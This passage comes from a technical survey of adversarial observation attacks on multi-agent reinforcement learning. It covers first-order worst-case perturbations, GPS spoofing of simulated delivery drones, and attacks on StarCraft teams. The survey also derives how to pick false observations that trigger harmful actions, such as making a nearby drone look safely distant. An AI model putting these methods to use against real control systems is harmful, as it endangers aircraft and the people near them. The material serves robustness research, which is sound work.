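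He et al.'s experiments have the same limitation, because the adversaries came from training with their own neural-network method, RMAAC. He et al. compared RMAAC with MADDPG and with M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG that prepares each agent for unexpected behaviour by the others. In five particle-world tasks with two kinds of perturbation, RMAAC had the highest average reward in every case but one.

One kind of perturbation adds the adversary's choice directly to the true state. For the other, the adversary chooses only the mean of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and the perturbation is drawn at random from it. The limit of 0.5 then seems to apply to the mean, so the perturbation itself is unbounded and will usually be larger than 0.5. The results for the Gaussian perturbation therefore aren't measurements under a fixed budget in either norm.

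Robust training also had a drawback. Without perturbation, RMAAC outperformed the other methods in only one of the five tasks, a game in which slow predators chase faster prey.

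## The worst L2 perturbation to first order: aircraft under GPS spoofing

The adversaries of Han and colleagues and of He et al. are neural networks that must themselves be trained. Finding the worst case takes less computation when perturbations are small, because the loss is almost linear in the perturbation and a single gradient is enough. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* to train delivery drones whose GPS positions may be false. Their formula is for a weighted L∞ norm, but the L2 formula follows from the same argument.

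### Drones that share their positions

In the simulated airspace, two routes of about 10 kilometres cross at one waypoint and merge at a later one. The drones stay on their routes and control only their speed. Once per second, each drone slows down by 2.57 metres per second, speeds up by the same amount or holds its speed. All drones use the same policy, but each acts on its own observation. This observation is a table with one row for the drone itself and one for each of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row contains two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action.

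A drone receives a small penalty for each neighbour within 500 metres, and an extra penalty of 1 for each one within 100 metres, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The rewards depend on the true positions.

The drones have no radar. They learn where their neighbours are from the positions that the neighbours broadcast, and those come from GPS too, so a spoofer can falsify every row of the table at once. At each step, the drone sees a false table Ξ with probability R and the true table S otherwise. The false table must satisfy

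|Ξ − S| ≤ κ, entry by entry

where κ is 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. GPS errors between tall buildings range from 10 to 60 metres. A corruption level of R = 0.35 therefore means that 35 percent of the observations are false, and says nothing about the size of the errors.

Dividing each entry by its limit turns this box into an L∞ ball of radius 1. The perturbation to the 12 position coordinates of six drones can have an L2 length of up to 60√12, or about 208 metres. Two drones can appear up to 170 metres closer together or farther apart than they are.

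### The worst perturbation from one gradient

Let L be the loss that the attacker wants to increase, as a function of the observation, and let g be its gradient at the true observation s. Let β be the smoothness constant, i.e. the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the L2 norm. For any perturbation δ, a standard inequality says that

|L(s + δ) − L(s) − g·δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖₂²

The linear term g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ points along g. Under an L2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation to first order and the resulting loss are therefore

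δ = εg/‖g‖₂, loss ≈ ε‖g‖₂

The linear estimate is off by at most βε²/2 for every δ in the ball, so the true maximum is within βε²/2 of ε‖g‖₂. The perturbation given by the formula can fall short of the true maximum by up to βε², because the estimate may be too high for this perturbation and too low for the best one.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can move each feature by ε independently, so it moves each one in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The loss is about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. With d features, the error in this estimate can be up to βdε²/2, since the perturbation's L2 length can reach ε√d.

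If g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the worst L2 perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which causes a loss of about 0.5. The worst L∞ perturbation is (0.1, 0.1), which causes a loss of about 0.7. The L∞ loss is larger almost entirely because the perturbation is longer. Scaled down to an L2 length of 0.1, it would cause a loss of 0.495. If β = 10, the true maximum loss is between 0.45 and 0.55 under L2, and between 0.6 and 0.8 under L∞.

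Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state that for any norm, the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is the sum of absolute values. In their tests on image classifiers, the first-order predictions were close to the damage from attacks.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues first applied the formulas to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), where they attacked Atari-playing policies. An L∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. For the L2 attacks, they multiplied the budget by √d so that the L2 ball contained the L∞ ball. With d = 28,224 inputs, a nominal L2 budget of 0.001 is actually 0.168.

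For the drones, the quantity that the attacker lowers is V, the value of the policy. Zongo and colleagues show that, to first order, the worst false table and its value are

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S)), V(Ξ) ≈ V(S) − ‖κ ⊙ ∇V(S)‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If L_V is the smoothness constant of V, the estimate of the lowest value is off by at most (L_V/2)‖κ‖₂². An L2 attacker with a budget of 1 in the rescaled features would instead show S − κ ⊙ κ ⊙ ∇V(S)/‖κ ⊙ ∇V(S)‖₂, and would lower the value by ‖κ ⊙ ∇V(S)‖₂. If only the 12 position coordinates matter, the box attack lowers the value by up to √12, or 3.5, times as much.

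The error bound is small only if the box is small, and this box is large. The factor ‖κ‖₂²/2 is about 21,600 square metres, and the shifts are comparable to the 100-metre distance at which the penalty jumps. Zongo and colleagues also treat their critic as piecewise affine, meaning linear within each of many regions. Its gradient then jumps at the boundaries between regions, so L_V is infinite. They therefore replace the bound with G‖κ‖₂, where G is the largest change in the gradient inside the box. If the whole box lies in one region, G is zero and the formula is exact, but that is unlikely for a box 120 metres wide in each coordinate. The critic also combines the neighbours' rows with attention, which in its usual form isn't piecewise affine.

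### Separate and joint budgets

For a team, let gᵢ be the gradient of the team's loss with respect to agent i's observation. If the attacker has a separate L2 budget of ε for each agent, it perturbs each observation along its own gradient, and the losses add:

loss ≈ ε(‖g₁‖₂ + … + ‖gₙ‖₂)

With one joint L2 budget of ε, the gradients form a single long vector, and the losses combine as a root of squares:

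loss ≈ ε√(‖g₁‖₂² + … + ‖gₙ‖₂²)

The attacker then makes the length of each agent's perturbation proportional to the length of that agent's gradient. If two agents have gradients of length 3 and 4, a joint L2 budget of 0.1 gives them perturbations of length 0.06 and 0.08.

| Lengths of the agents' gradients | Separate L2 budgets of 0.1 | Joint L2 budget of 0.1 | Joint L2 budget of 0.1√n |
|---|---|---|---|
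| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 for each of 64 agents | 6.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

Limiting the attacker to one budget shared across all agents protects a team most when the agents matter equally. If only one agent matters, sharing makes no difference, because the attacker uses the full budget on that agent either way. Under L∞, separate and joint budgets are the same, and the loss is about ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients' entries.

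Losses add across agents only to first order. Suppose the loss is the product of two agents' errors, as when one agent in the right place is enough. At the true observations both gradients are zero, so the formula predicts no loss. But an attacker with a joint L2 budget of ε can give each agent an error of ε/√2 and cause a loss of ε²/2, which is the most the error bound allows, since β is 1 here.

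When an attacker spoofs one broadcast, every drone in range receives the same false position, a constraint that none of these formulas include. If drones B and C both listen to drone A, and the gradients with respect to A's position are h_B and h_C, the loss under L2 is about ε‖h_B + h_C‖₂. With h_B = (3, 0) and h_C = (−3, 0), this loss is zero, whereas sending B and C different false positions would cause a loss of 6ε. The attack by Zongo and colleagues calculates a false table for each drone separately, so it may show A in two places at once. It is therefore a better model of tampering with each drone's receiver than of a single false broadcast.

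### A dangerous-looking state or a dangerous action

So far the loss could be any smooth function. For an observation attack, the obvious choice is to look for a false state with a low value, which means following the gradient ∇V(ŝ). But the drone isn't in that state. It only acts as if it were, and the consequences depend on the true state s. An attacker who wants to trigger a harmful action should lower Σₐ π(a | ŝ)Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the true state. Its gradient is

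Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | ŝ)

Since V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)Q(s, a), the product rule shows how the two gradients are related at the true observation:

∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) + Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

The attacker needs the second term, because the first measures how much better or worse off the agent would be if the world itself were different, and the attacker can't change the world.

The first term can outweigh the second and reverse the direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone is 150 metres behind another. When its reading of the gap is ŝ, it changes its speed by 0.02(ŝ − 200) metres per second, so with a true reading it slows down by 1 metre per second. Let the value of changing speed by a at a true gap of s be Q(s, a) = 0.01s − 0.2a. With a single reading, the L2 and L∞ norms are the same. V then rises by 0.006 for each metre added to the true gap, while the value of the action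 the drone takes falls by 0.004 for each metre added to the reading alone.

| Reading shown (limit 60 m) | Speed change | Value of the shown state | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m, the truth | −1.0 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 90 m, lowest V | −2.2 | 1.34 | 1.94 |
| 210 m, most harmful action | +0.2 | 2.06 | 1.46 |

An attacker who minimizes V makes the other drone look dangerously close, so the attacked drone brakes harder and is safer than before. The harmful attack instead makes the gap look safe.

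Zhang and colleagues warned about this in 2020, and their results fit the warning. PPO's critic estimates only the value of states, so their critic-based attack on PPO agents minimized V(ŝ). On the simulated humanoid, with an L∞ budget of 0.075, the agent scored 5,495 under this attack, more than its 5,271 without an attack. A poor critic may partly explain why the attack failed.

For agents with continuous actions, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) moves the observation along a gradient scaled to an L2 length of 1, and keeps a candidate only if the action it triggers is bad in the true state. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the gradient uses the value of that action in the false state. They found that correcting this made the attack more successful, and *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses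 the corrected gradient.

The correct target has zero gradient when the policy already takes the best continuous action and that action isn't at the edge of the permitted range, because a small change of action then has no first-order effect on Q. The first-order formula predicts no loss, so the attacker has to search larger perturbations. In that case ∇V consists entirely of the part that is irrelevant to the attacker.

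Zongo and colleagues minimize V(Ξ), the value of the false state. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) uses an objective of the same form, but there the world itself moves to the worst state with probability R, so the value of that state is the right quantity. GPS spoofing falsifies only the observation, and Zongo and colleagues state explicitly that the physical traffic follows its normal dynamics, so their setting doesn't justify minimizing V(Ξ).

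The paper's Proposition 1 uses the correct quantity. It assumes that the KL divergence between the policy's responses to the true and false observations is at most B on average, and concludes that one false observation lowers the value by at most Q_max√(2B) on average, where Q_max is the largest absolute action value. This bound holds for any norm. A corollary multiplies it by γR/(1−γ) to cover all later steps, but the corollary is false as stated because it uses the objective that contains V(Ξ). A drone that ignores its observations has B = 0, so the corollary implies a gap of zero, but V(Ξ) is still lower than V(S) whenever the false traffic looks worse than the real traffic.

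The proof does work for the reward lost through false observations, provided that B also holds in the states that the misled drones reach. Even then, the bound is useful only when B is very small. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, B must be less than about 0.0017 for the bound to fall below 2Q_max, the largest conceivable loss.

A second study of the same airspace, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), tested the two directions against each other. The attacker hides danger by making drones appear farther apart than they are. R now sets the size of the errors, through a box limit of 60R metres per position coordinate. The defence makes the situation look more dangerous to the policy. It moves the observed positions of each pair of drones towards each other by up to 42 metres per coordinate, then adjusts their speeds so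 that they seem to approach as fast as possible.

For a policy with no robust training, the defence reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all corruption levels. When GPS was accurate, it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08. False alarms can therefore do harm too, perhaps because a drone that brakes for no reason gets in the way of the one behind. But hiding danger with errors of up to 45 metres led to 0.23 near collisions per episode, almost three times the 0.08 from false alarms. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so this compares 23 near collisions with 8. The defence minimizes a hand-written safety margin instead of V, but a low-value target would usually give the same direction.

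### What robust training achieved

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy with PPO on true observations. They then froze it and used its critic to generate the false tables for training a second, robust policy. They raised the corruption level in stages from 0 to 0.5. They also applied two penalties based on the KL divergence to the robust policy, one for responding differently to true and false observations, and one for departing from the ordinary policy when the observation was true.

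The only baseline was the ordinary policy. The results are averages over 100 episodes for each corruption level from 0 to 1, with the box limits given above. The near-collision counts are approximate because they were read from a graph.

| Corruption level R | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | comparable | comparable |
| 0.25 | near zero | near zero |
| 0.35 | rising | near zero |
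| 0.95 | 18 per episode | 5 per episode |

The robust policy also kept the drones farther apart at every corruption level. The attack was clearly harmful despite its questionable target, since it caused about 18 near collisions per episode. However, an attack aimed at the triggered action might cause more. The attack in training also came from the ordinary policy's critic, so it didn't look for weaknesses specific to the robust policy. The 5 near collisions at R = 0.95 are therefore not a worst case. (The counts aren't comparable with those of Zongo and Wei, whose attack works differently.)

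In clean conditions, the robust policy was about as safe as the ordinary one, but Zongo and colleagues give no exact figures. They report only near collisions and separation distances, not flight times or throughput. A policy could be just as safe but slow the aircraft down and deliver fewer packages, so the full effect of robust training on performance is unknown.

Both penalties were necessary. Without the penalty that kept the policy close to the ordinary policy, training became unstable and near collisions were frequent even at R = 0. Without the penalty for inconsistent responses, the policy did well at low corruption levels but deteriorated sharply above about 0.5.

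In these tests, the attacker's opportunities were independent from one second to the next. Real spoofers usually take over a receiver and then shift its position gradually, so that the false track looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect the advantage of their robust policy to shrink against such persistent attacks.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests a gradual attack on a single drone among moving obstacles. The attack shifts the drone's apparent position directly away from the nearest obstacle by at most 8 metres in a straight line, which is an L2 budget on position. This direction is the gradient of the distance to the obstacle, so the shift is the worst L2 perturbation for making that obstacle look far away. For a single obstacle, the first-order formula is exact. The attack needs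 no critic, and it aims to make the drone avoid obstacles too little instead of targeting a low-value state. Under most policies the drone still reached its destination, but under many it took a longer route.

Panda and colleagues also tested a constant position error. They counted a flight as successful if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, even if it came too close to an obstacle on the way. Their own policy, trained on progressively stronger gradient attacks, succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of flights. The best of the other robustly trained policies succeeded in only 20 to 24 percent, and several of them did worse than a policy with no robust training.

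## Measured losses in StarCraft teams

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, researchers can measure how often an observation attack makes a team lose battles that it would otherwise almost always win. Most of the scores in this section are for attacks with L∞ budgets, though the earliest study measured its perturbations in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. None of the scores is for an L2 budget. One recent attack has an L2 limit, but its StarCraft results appear only in a chart.

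### How the benchmark keeps score

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) turned small battles from the game into a benchmark for cooperative teams. Each agent controls one unit and observes only the units within its sight range, including their positions and health. At each step, an agent can move, stop or attack an enemy within reach. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units, and the team wins by killing all of them before time runs out. On the 2s3z map, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range.

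By default, the agents share one point for each point of damage they do, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. The benchmark then rescales the total so that a perfect battle earns 20 points. On 2s3z, the win is worth about 4 of those 20 points. All rewards below are undiscounted totals per battle.

Most of the attacked teams were trained with QMIX or MAPPO. In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates the value of every action, and during training a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's reward. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO in which a central critic guides the training. In battle, agents trained with either algorithm choose their actions based on their own observations.

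### One Stalker with false observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) published what they believed to be the first study of attacks on cooperative teams, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They altered the observations of one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z and left the other four agents' observations unchanged.

The attack has two steps. The attacker first learns which action by the Stalker would hurt the team most. To do this, it uses reinforcement learning to train a separate network that controls the Stalker while the other agents' policies stay fixed. This network receives more reward when the team receives less. The attacker doesn't rely on QMIX's mixing network because that network learned from agents that choose their best actions, so its estimates are poor when one of them does not. In the second step, the attacker searches for a false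 observation that makes the Stalker choose the harmful action. The search uses gradients, so it requires access to the Stalker's network.

To test the first step separately, Lin and colleagues let the attacker control the Stalker's actions directly, for 500 battles per method:

| How the attacker chose the Stalker's actions | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
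| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned, favouring actions that are easier to trigger | 9.35 | 0% |

When the attacker could only change the Stalker's observations, the best version of the attack lowered the reward to 9.38, and the team won none of its 100 battles. This was almost as damaging as direct control.

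Most of that damage occurs even if the Stalker acts at random. The team loses 8.9 points when one Stalker does so, compared with 10.6 under the learned attack. The two sides have equal forces, and the team apparently can't make up for losing the help of one unit in five. The loss therefore reflects how much the team depends on each member as well as how easily an attacker can mislead one.

The learned attack changed how the Stalker behaved. Under the simpler attacks based on QMIX's own estimates, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and was still hiding when the battle ended. Under the learned attack, it hid until its team was almost defeated, then walked towards the enemy and died. Sometimes it also drew teammates away from the fight.

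A harmful action is useless to the attacker if no available false observation triggers it. The attack in the last row of the table therefore penalizes actions that the Stalker's network rates far below its preferred one. When the search could change features only in small fixed steps of 0.1, the team still won 83 percent of its battles against the learned attack and 81 percent with the penalty, but only 2 percent when the attack aimed for the action that the Stalker's own network rated lowest. This supposedly weaker choice did far more damage because the search could trigger it more often. An optimal adversary would consider only actions that it can trigger, whereas the two-step attack chooses the action first and only partly accounts for whether the search can trigger it.

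### Measuring the size in L1

The Stalker's network had 96 input features, each between −1 and 1. In the best attack, the search produced perturbations with an average L1 norm of 8.33. This average isn't a budget in the sense used so far, because it wasn't a limit set in advance.

It also leaves the L2 norm uncertain. If the perturbation were spread evenly over all 96 features, an L1 norm of 8.33 would correspond to an L2 norm of 0.85. If it moved only a few features from one end of their range to the other, the L2 norm would be about 4. The search changes two features at a time, so its perturbations are probably far from even.

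The choice of norm could reverse which of two attacks counts as larger. Lin and colleagues also tried a repeated gradient-sign attack, which tends to change all features by similar amounts. Its average L1 norm was 20.4, compared with 8.33 for the two-feature search, but it did less damage. The team kept 11.6 points and won 7 percent of its battles. A perturbation with an L1 norm of 20.4 spread evenly over all features has an L2 norm of 2.1. If the two-feature search concentrated its changes evenly on ten features, it would have the larger L2 norm, at 2.6.

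Some features, such as a unit's type, can take only certain values, so a false value in between might be easy to detect. Lin and colleagues repeated the test, changing only the continuous features, and found no major difference.

### QMIX and MAPPO under the same L∞ budget

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) limited the perturbation to a fixed L∞ budget of 0.05. Their greedy attack takes a single gradient step to make the agent's preferred action less attractive, without considering which action the agent will choose instead. They tested QMIX and MAPPO on 2s3z and on 11m, where each side has 11 marines. They don't specify how many agents they attacked.

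| Map and algorithm (L∞, ε = 0.05) | Win rate, clean | Win rate, attacked | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Enemies killed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 19.7 | 11.9 | 1.7 of 5 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 20.0 | 17.9 | 4.3 of 5 |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 20.0 | 9.8 | 5.5 of 11 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 20.0 | 14.6 | 8.7 of 11 |

Figures from Guo, Chen and colleagues show that the attack cut QMIX's win rate from 100 percent to below 15 percent. MAPPO still won about two thirds of its battles on 2s3z and almost a third on 11m, although they write in their discussion that both algorithms fell from 100 percent to below 15 percent.

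Each result comes from 32 battles, so the percentages are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for MAPPO's 65.6 percent win rate runs from about 48 to 80 percent. The difference between the algorithms on 2s3z, 21 wins against 3, is still too large for random variation between battles to explain.

During battle, agents from both algorithms use the same kind of network, so Guo, Chen and colleagues suspect that the central network used in training causes the difference between them. But a single gradient step is a weak attack, and it may simply work better on QMIX's action values than on MAPPO's probabilities.

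The same study includes a test in which the attacker controls the actions of one agent, the traitor. On 2s3z, the traitor reduced MAPPO's win rate to zero and its reward to 11.6. The MAPPO team therefore depended heavily on each of its members, as Lin and colleagues' QMIX team did. It did better under the observation attack because the false observations caused fewer harmful actions, not because its other members could make up for them.

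### Training choices that change the loss

Guo, Chen and colleagues compared algorithms using one set of training settings for each. The much larger study by Li and colleagues suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on these settings. In 9 of its 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected performance more than switching to another algorithm. Li and colleagues varied 15 settings to produce 34 versions of the training set-up, and tested each version on all 18 tasks under 27 conditions with five random seeds. The resulting 82,620 experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours.

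None of the 18 tasks was a StarCraft battle. Li and colleagues measured performance under a worst-case observation attack in four of the 27 conditions. The attack was either greedy or learned, with a budget of either 0.1 on every agent or 0.2 on one agent. They don't state which norm the budget uses. The greedy attack is the maximal-action-difference attack from 2020, and the learned attacks include a two-step method similar to that of Lin and colleagues.

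The paper plots the drops instead of listing them, and relates them to performance without an attack. The teams that cooperated best were usually also the most robust when disturbances did little damage, but this link weakened steadily as the damage grew. A high score without an attack is therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform under a severe one.

In one task, two quadrotors had to fly to separate targets while both were under a greedy attack. They got near their targets but couldn't hold their positions. Li and colleagues also measured *resilience*, which is how well a team performs after an attack stops, starting from the state the attack left it in. The quadrotors recovered and flew to their targets.

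Several training choices helped on average:

- Li and colleagues saved the version of the team with the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience, instead of the last one. Robustness kept changing after clean performance had settled, and this choice improved it by 13.6 percent on average.
- They let the critic learn faster than the policy.
- They replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with leaky ReLU, which still passes on a small signal when its input is negative.
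- For MAPPO and its relative HAPPO, they encouraged more exploration.

Two standard techniques, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) and PopArt, made results worse on average. GAE estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, and PopArt rescales the values the critic learns to predict.

Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 34.8 percent and clean performance by 52.6 percent. These figures are probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. Some changes also lost their benefit when combined with others. Leaky ReLU and training without GAE each helped as the only change, but both had negative weights in a regression on the combined settings.

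Some of the advice doesn't transfer to StarCraft either. Sharing one network among all agents lowered performance in most of the 18 tasks, but it is important in StarCraft, where a MAPPO team's clean score fell without it from 18.6 to 11.6 on a map with three marines, and from 28.7 to 25.2 on 2s3z (on a different reward scale from the one above). Training without GAE or PopArt made almost no difference there. Li and colleagues report only clean scores for StarCraft, so these tests don't show which settings make a StarCraft team robust.

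### Attacks without access to the policies

Both Lin and colleagues and Guo, Chen and colleagues calculate perturbations from the agents' own networks. Andam and colleagues study how much damage an attacker can do without using those networks. Their misalignment attack, described earlier, makes each agent's observation hard to predict from those of its teammates. StarCraft is a natural target for this attack because a good team concentrates its fire on the weakest enemy. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, the team spreads its fire and kills more slowly.

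The attack was tested under L∞ budgets on six StarCraft maps, mostly against MAPPO teams. Three maps come from the original benchmark, with up to 27 agents, and three come from its successor, SMACv2, which varies the units and their starting positions. The attacker collected observations over 5,000 steps to train its prediction network, though in a separate test 1,000 steps were often sufficient.

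Andam and colleagues show the rewards as curves over 50 battles per budget and give no win rates. They compare the misalignment attack with three others: one that has full access to the policies, one that learns to imitate them from observations and actions, and one that adds random noise. On five of the six maps, the misalignment attack did more damage than the imitation attack at many budgets, although it used less information. On a map with 10 marines against 11, and on one of the SMACv2 maps, the damage came very close to that of the attack with full access.

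The attack with full access is greedy, however, so a learned attack with the same access might do considerably more damage.

The other new attack, which pushes the observations in mutually perpendicular directions without being able to read them, was much less successful. On three of the six maps, it did little more damage than random noise, though Andam and colleagues used the most damaging of several kinds of noise at each budget.

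They also found that, at larger budgets, the misalignment attack tended to hurt QMIX teams more than MAPPO teams. The attack doesn't use the victims' gradients, so gradient quality can't explain the difference. The result therefore supports Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that MAPPO is more robust. In a simpler game, where agents collect food on a grid, the two algorithms did almost equally well under attack.

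### Which agents to attack

An attacker who can reach only some of the agents would like to pick the most damaging group to attack. Lin and colleagues always attacked a Stalker chosen in advance, so their results don't show whether a Zealot would have been a better target.

Andam and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which agents to attack using only observations. The attacker picks the agents whose observations its network predicts best from those of their teammates. They reason that these agents hold information that most of the team shares, so falsifying their observations should most disrupt the team's shared view of the game.

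To test the rule separately from the attack, they combined it with the perpendicular perturbations and compared agents chosen by the rule with agents picked at random. The table shows the additional loss in percentage points of the clean reward. A negative number means the rule reduced the damage.

| Map and number of attacked agents | L∞, ε = 0.05 | L∞, ε = 0.09 | L∞, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
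| 10 marines against 11, 3 attacked | 8.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 marines against 11, 7 attacked | 14.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| MMM2 (a mixed team), 3 attacked | −3.3 | −0.7 | 6.3 |
| MMM2, 7 attacked | 2.8 | −1.2 | 7.1 |

The rule increased the damage in 7 of the 12 cases. Averaged over all the StarCraft tests, including some not listed here, it added 6.3 points. It is therefore better than a random choice on average, but unreliable in any single case.

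Its weakness may be that it ignores how far an agent's actions move under attack and how much those actions affect the team's reward, which are what matter in the weighted bound for a team. An agent can have a very predictable observation but little influence on the battle. For small teams, an evaluator could try every group. There are 120 ways to choose three agents out of ten, so running 50 battles for each group would take 6,000 battles per attack and budget.

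*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham et al., 2023) describes an attack called c-MBA. The attacker learns a model of how the environment responds to the agents' actions, then uses it to search for perturbations that will lead the team into a bad state. The attacker can also use the model to choose which agents to perturb. Andam and colleagues classify c-MBA as an attack with full access to the policies. Pham and colleagues tested it on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, not on StarCraft.

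### An attack with an L2 limit

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the set-up of Lin and colleagues, with one Stalker under attack in a QMIX team on 2s3z. The attacker is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and generates each perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. It learns from recordings of earlier attacks to favour perturbations that lowered the later reward more than expected.

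QMIX agents have recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier observations. A false observation can therefore influence an agent's actions several steps later, and the best perturbation at each step may depend on what the attacker showed before. An attacker with memory could have an advantage against these agents, although with a fixed budget per step, memory does not help it against an agent that acts only on its current observation.

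The StarCraft chart shows averages over 10 random seeds. According to He, Yu and colleagues, their attack reduced both reward and win rate more than each of five general-purpose methods did. They also report that it reduced reward more than Lin and colleagues' method. They call that method FGSMLW, so they probably tested the gradient-sign version, which left the team with 11.6 points, rather than the best version, which left it with 9.4. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the new attack is the strongest on this map. Even with full control of the Stalker, Lin and colleagues' learned attack only lowered the team's score to 9.35 points, so there may be little room for improvement on a similar team.

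The threat model limits the L2 norm of each perturbation to ε, but the paper gives no value of ε for StarCraft. It uses 1.5 for Atari games, whose observations have 28,224 pixel values. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 0.009. In an observation with 96 features, it would change each feature by about 0.15, roughly 17 times as much. The Atari value therefore does not indicate a suitable ε for StarCraft.

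It is also unclear how strictly the limit applies. Training penalizes the attacker for longer perturbations, but the published procedure has no step to shorten one that exceeds the limit.

In the paper's single-agent tests on the Atari game Breakout, with the L2 limit of 1.5, the attack reduced a PPO agent's average score from 427 to 7. A gradient-sign attack reduced it to 41.

### Why wins disappear faster than points

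In Guo, Chen and colleagues' test on 11m, MAPPO's win rate fell by 69 percent, but its reward fell by only 27 percent. The win rate also fell more than the reward in Zhou and Liu's battle game, where attacking half of the team cut the win rate from 66 percent to zero and the reward by 37 percent.

The scoring explains part of the difference. A StarCraft team earns most of its points for damage and kills, whether or not it wins. On 2s3z, a team that loses after nearly destroying the enemy still earns almost 16 of the 20 points. QMIX won no battles on 11m, so its 9.8 points came entirely from the damage it did and the average of 5.5 marines it killed.

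A win also depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team must do 100 points of damage before its own units die. Without an attack, it could do 115 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so it wins 99.9 percent of its battles. If an attack lowers that average to 90, it wins only 2 percent. The damage it actually does falls by only 10 percent, from about 100 to 90, because it never needed the capacity beyond 100. If the reward is up to 16 points for damage and 4 for a win, the team's average reward falls from 20 to about 14.5.

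A team with a win rate near 100 percent can still be close to losing, and a win rate of zero can mean either narrow defeats or routs. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the win rate fell to 3.4 percent when the Stalker acted at random, which left almost no room for the learned attack to lower it further, but the reward was still lower under the learned attack.

The bounds from earlier sections apply to win rates too, with a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. Suppose the total variation distance between the team's joint action distributions with and without an attack is at most δ at every step, whatever the agents have observed so far. By the coupling argument, a battle of T steps then goes exactly as it would have gone without the attack with probability at least (1−δ)ᵀ. The win rate can fall by at most

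1 − (1−δ)ᵀ

For a battle of 60 steps, the bound is 45 percentage points if δ is 0.01 and 6 points if δ is 0.001. It gives no useful guarantee for the QMIX teams in these experiments, because their agents always choose the action with the highest estimated value. δ is therefore 1 as soon as the attacker can change a single action.

### The StarCraft results together

The table lists the attacks on StarCraft teams. Scores are average rewards, with win rates in brackets.

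| Study, map and algorithm | Agents attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Norm and ε | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2s3z, QMIX | 1 of 5 | Stalker's network | L1, average 8.33, no fixed ε | 20.0 (99.8%) | 9.4 (0%) |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2s3z, QMIX | Not specified | Agents' networks | L∞, 0.05 | 19.7 (96.9%) | 11.9 (9.4%) |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2s3z, MAPPO | Not specified | Agents' networks | L∞, 0.05 | 20.0 (100%) | 17.9 (65.6%) |
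| Guo, Chen and colleagues, 11m, QMIX | Not specified | Agents' networks | L∞, 0.05 | 20.0 (100%) | 9.8 (0%) |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues, 11m, MAPPO | Not specified | Agents' networks | L∞, 0.05 | 20.0 (100%) | 14.6 (31.3%) |
| Andam and colleagues, six maps, mainly MAPPO | All or some | Observations only, or none | L∞, several values | Chart only | Chart only |
| He, Yu and colleagues, 2s3z, QMIX | 1 of 5 | Not specified for StarCraft | L2, ε not given | Chart only | Chart only |

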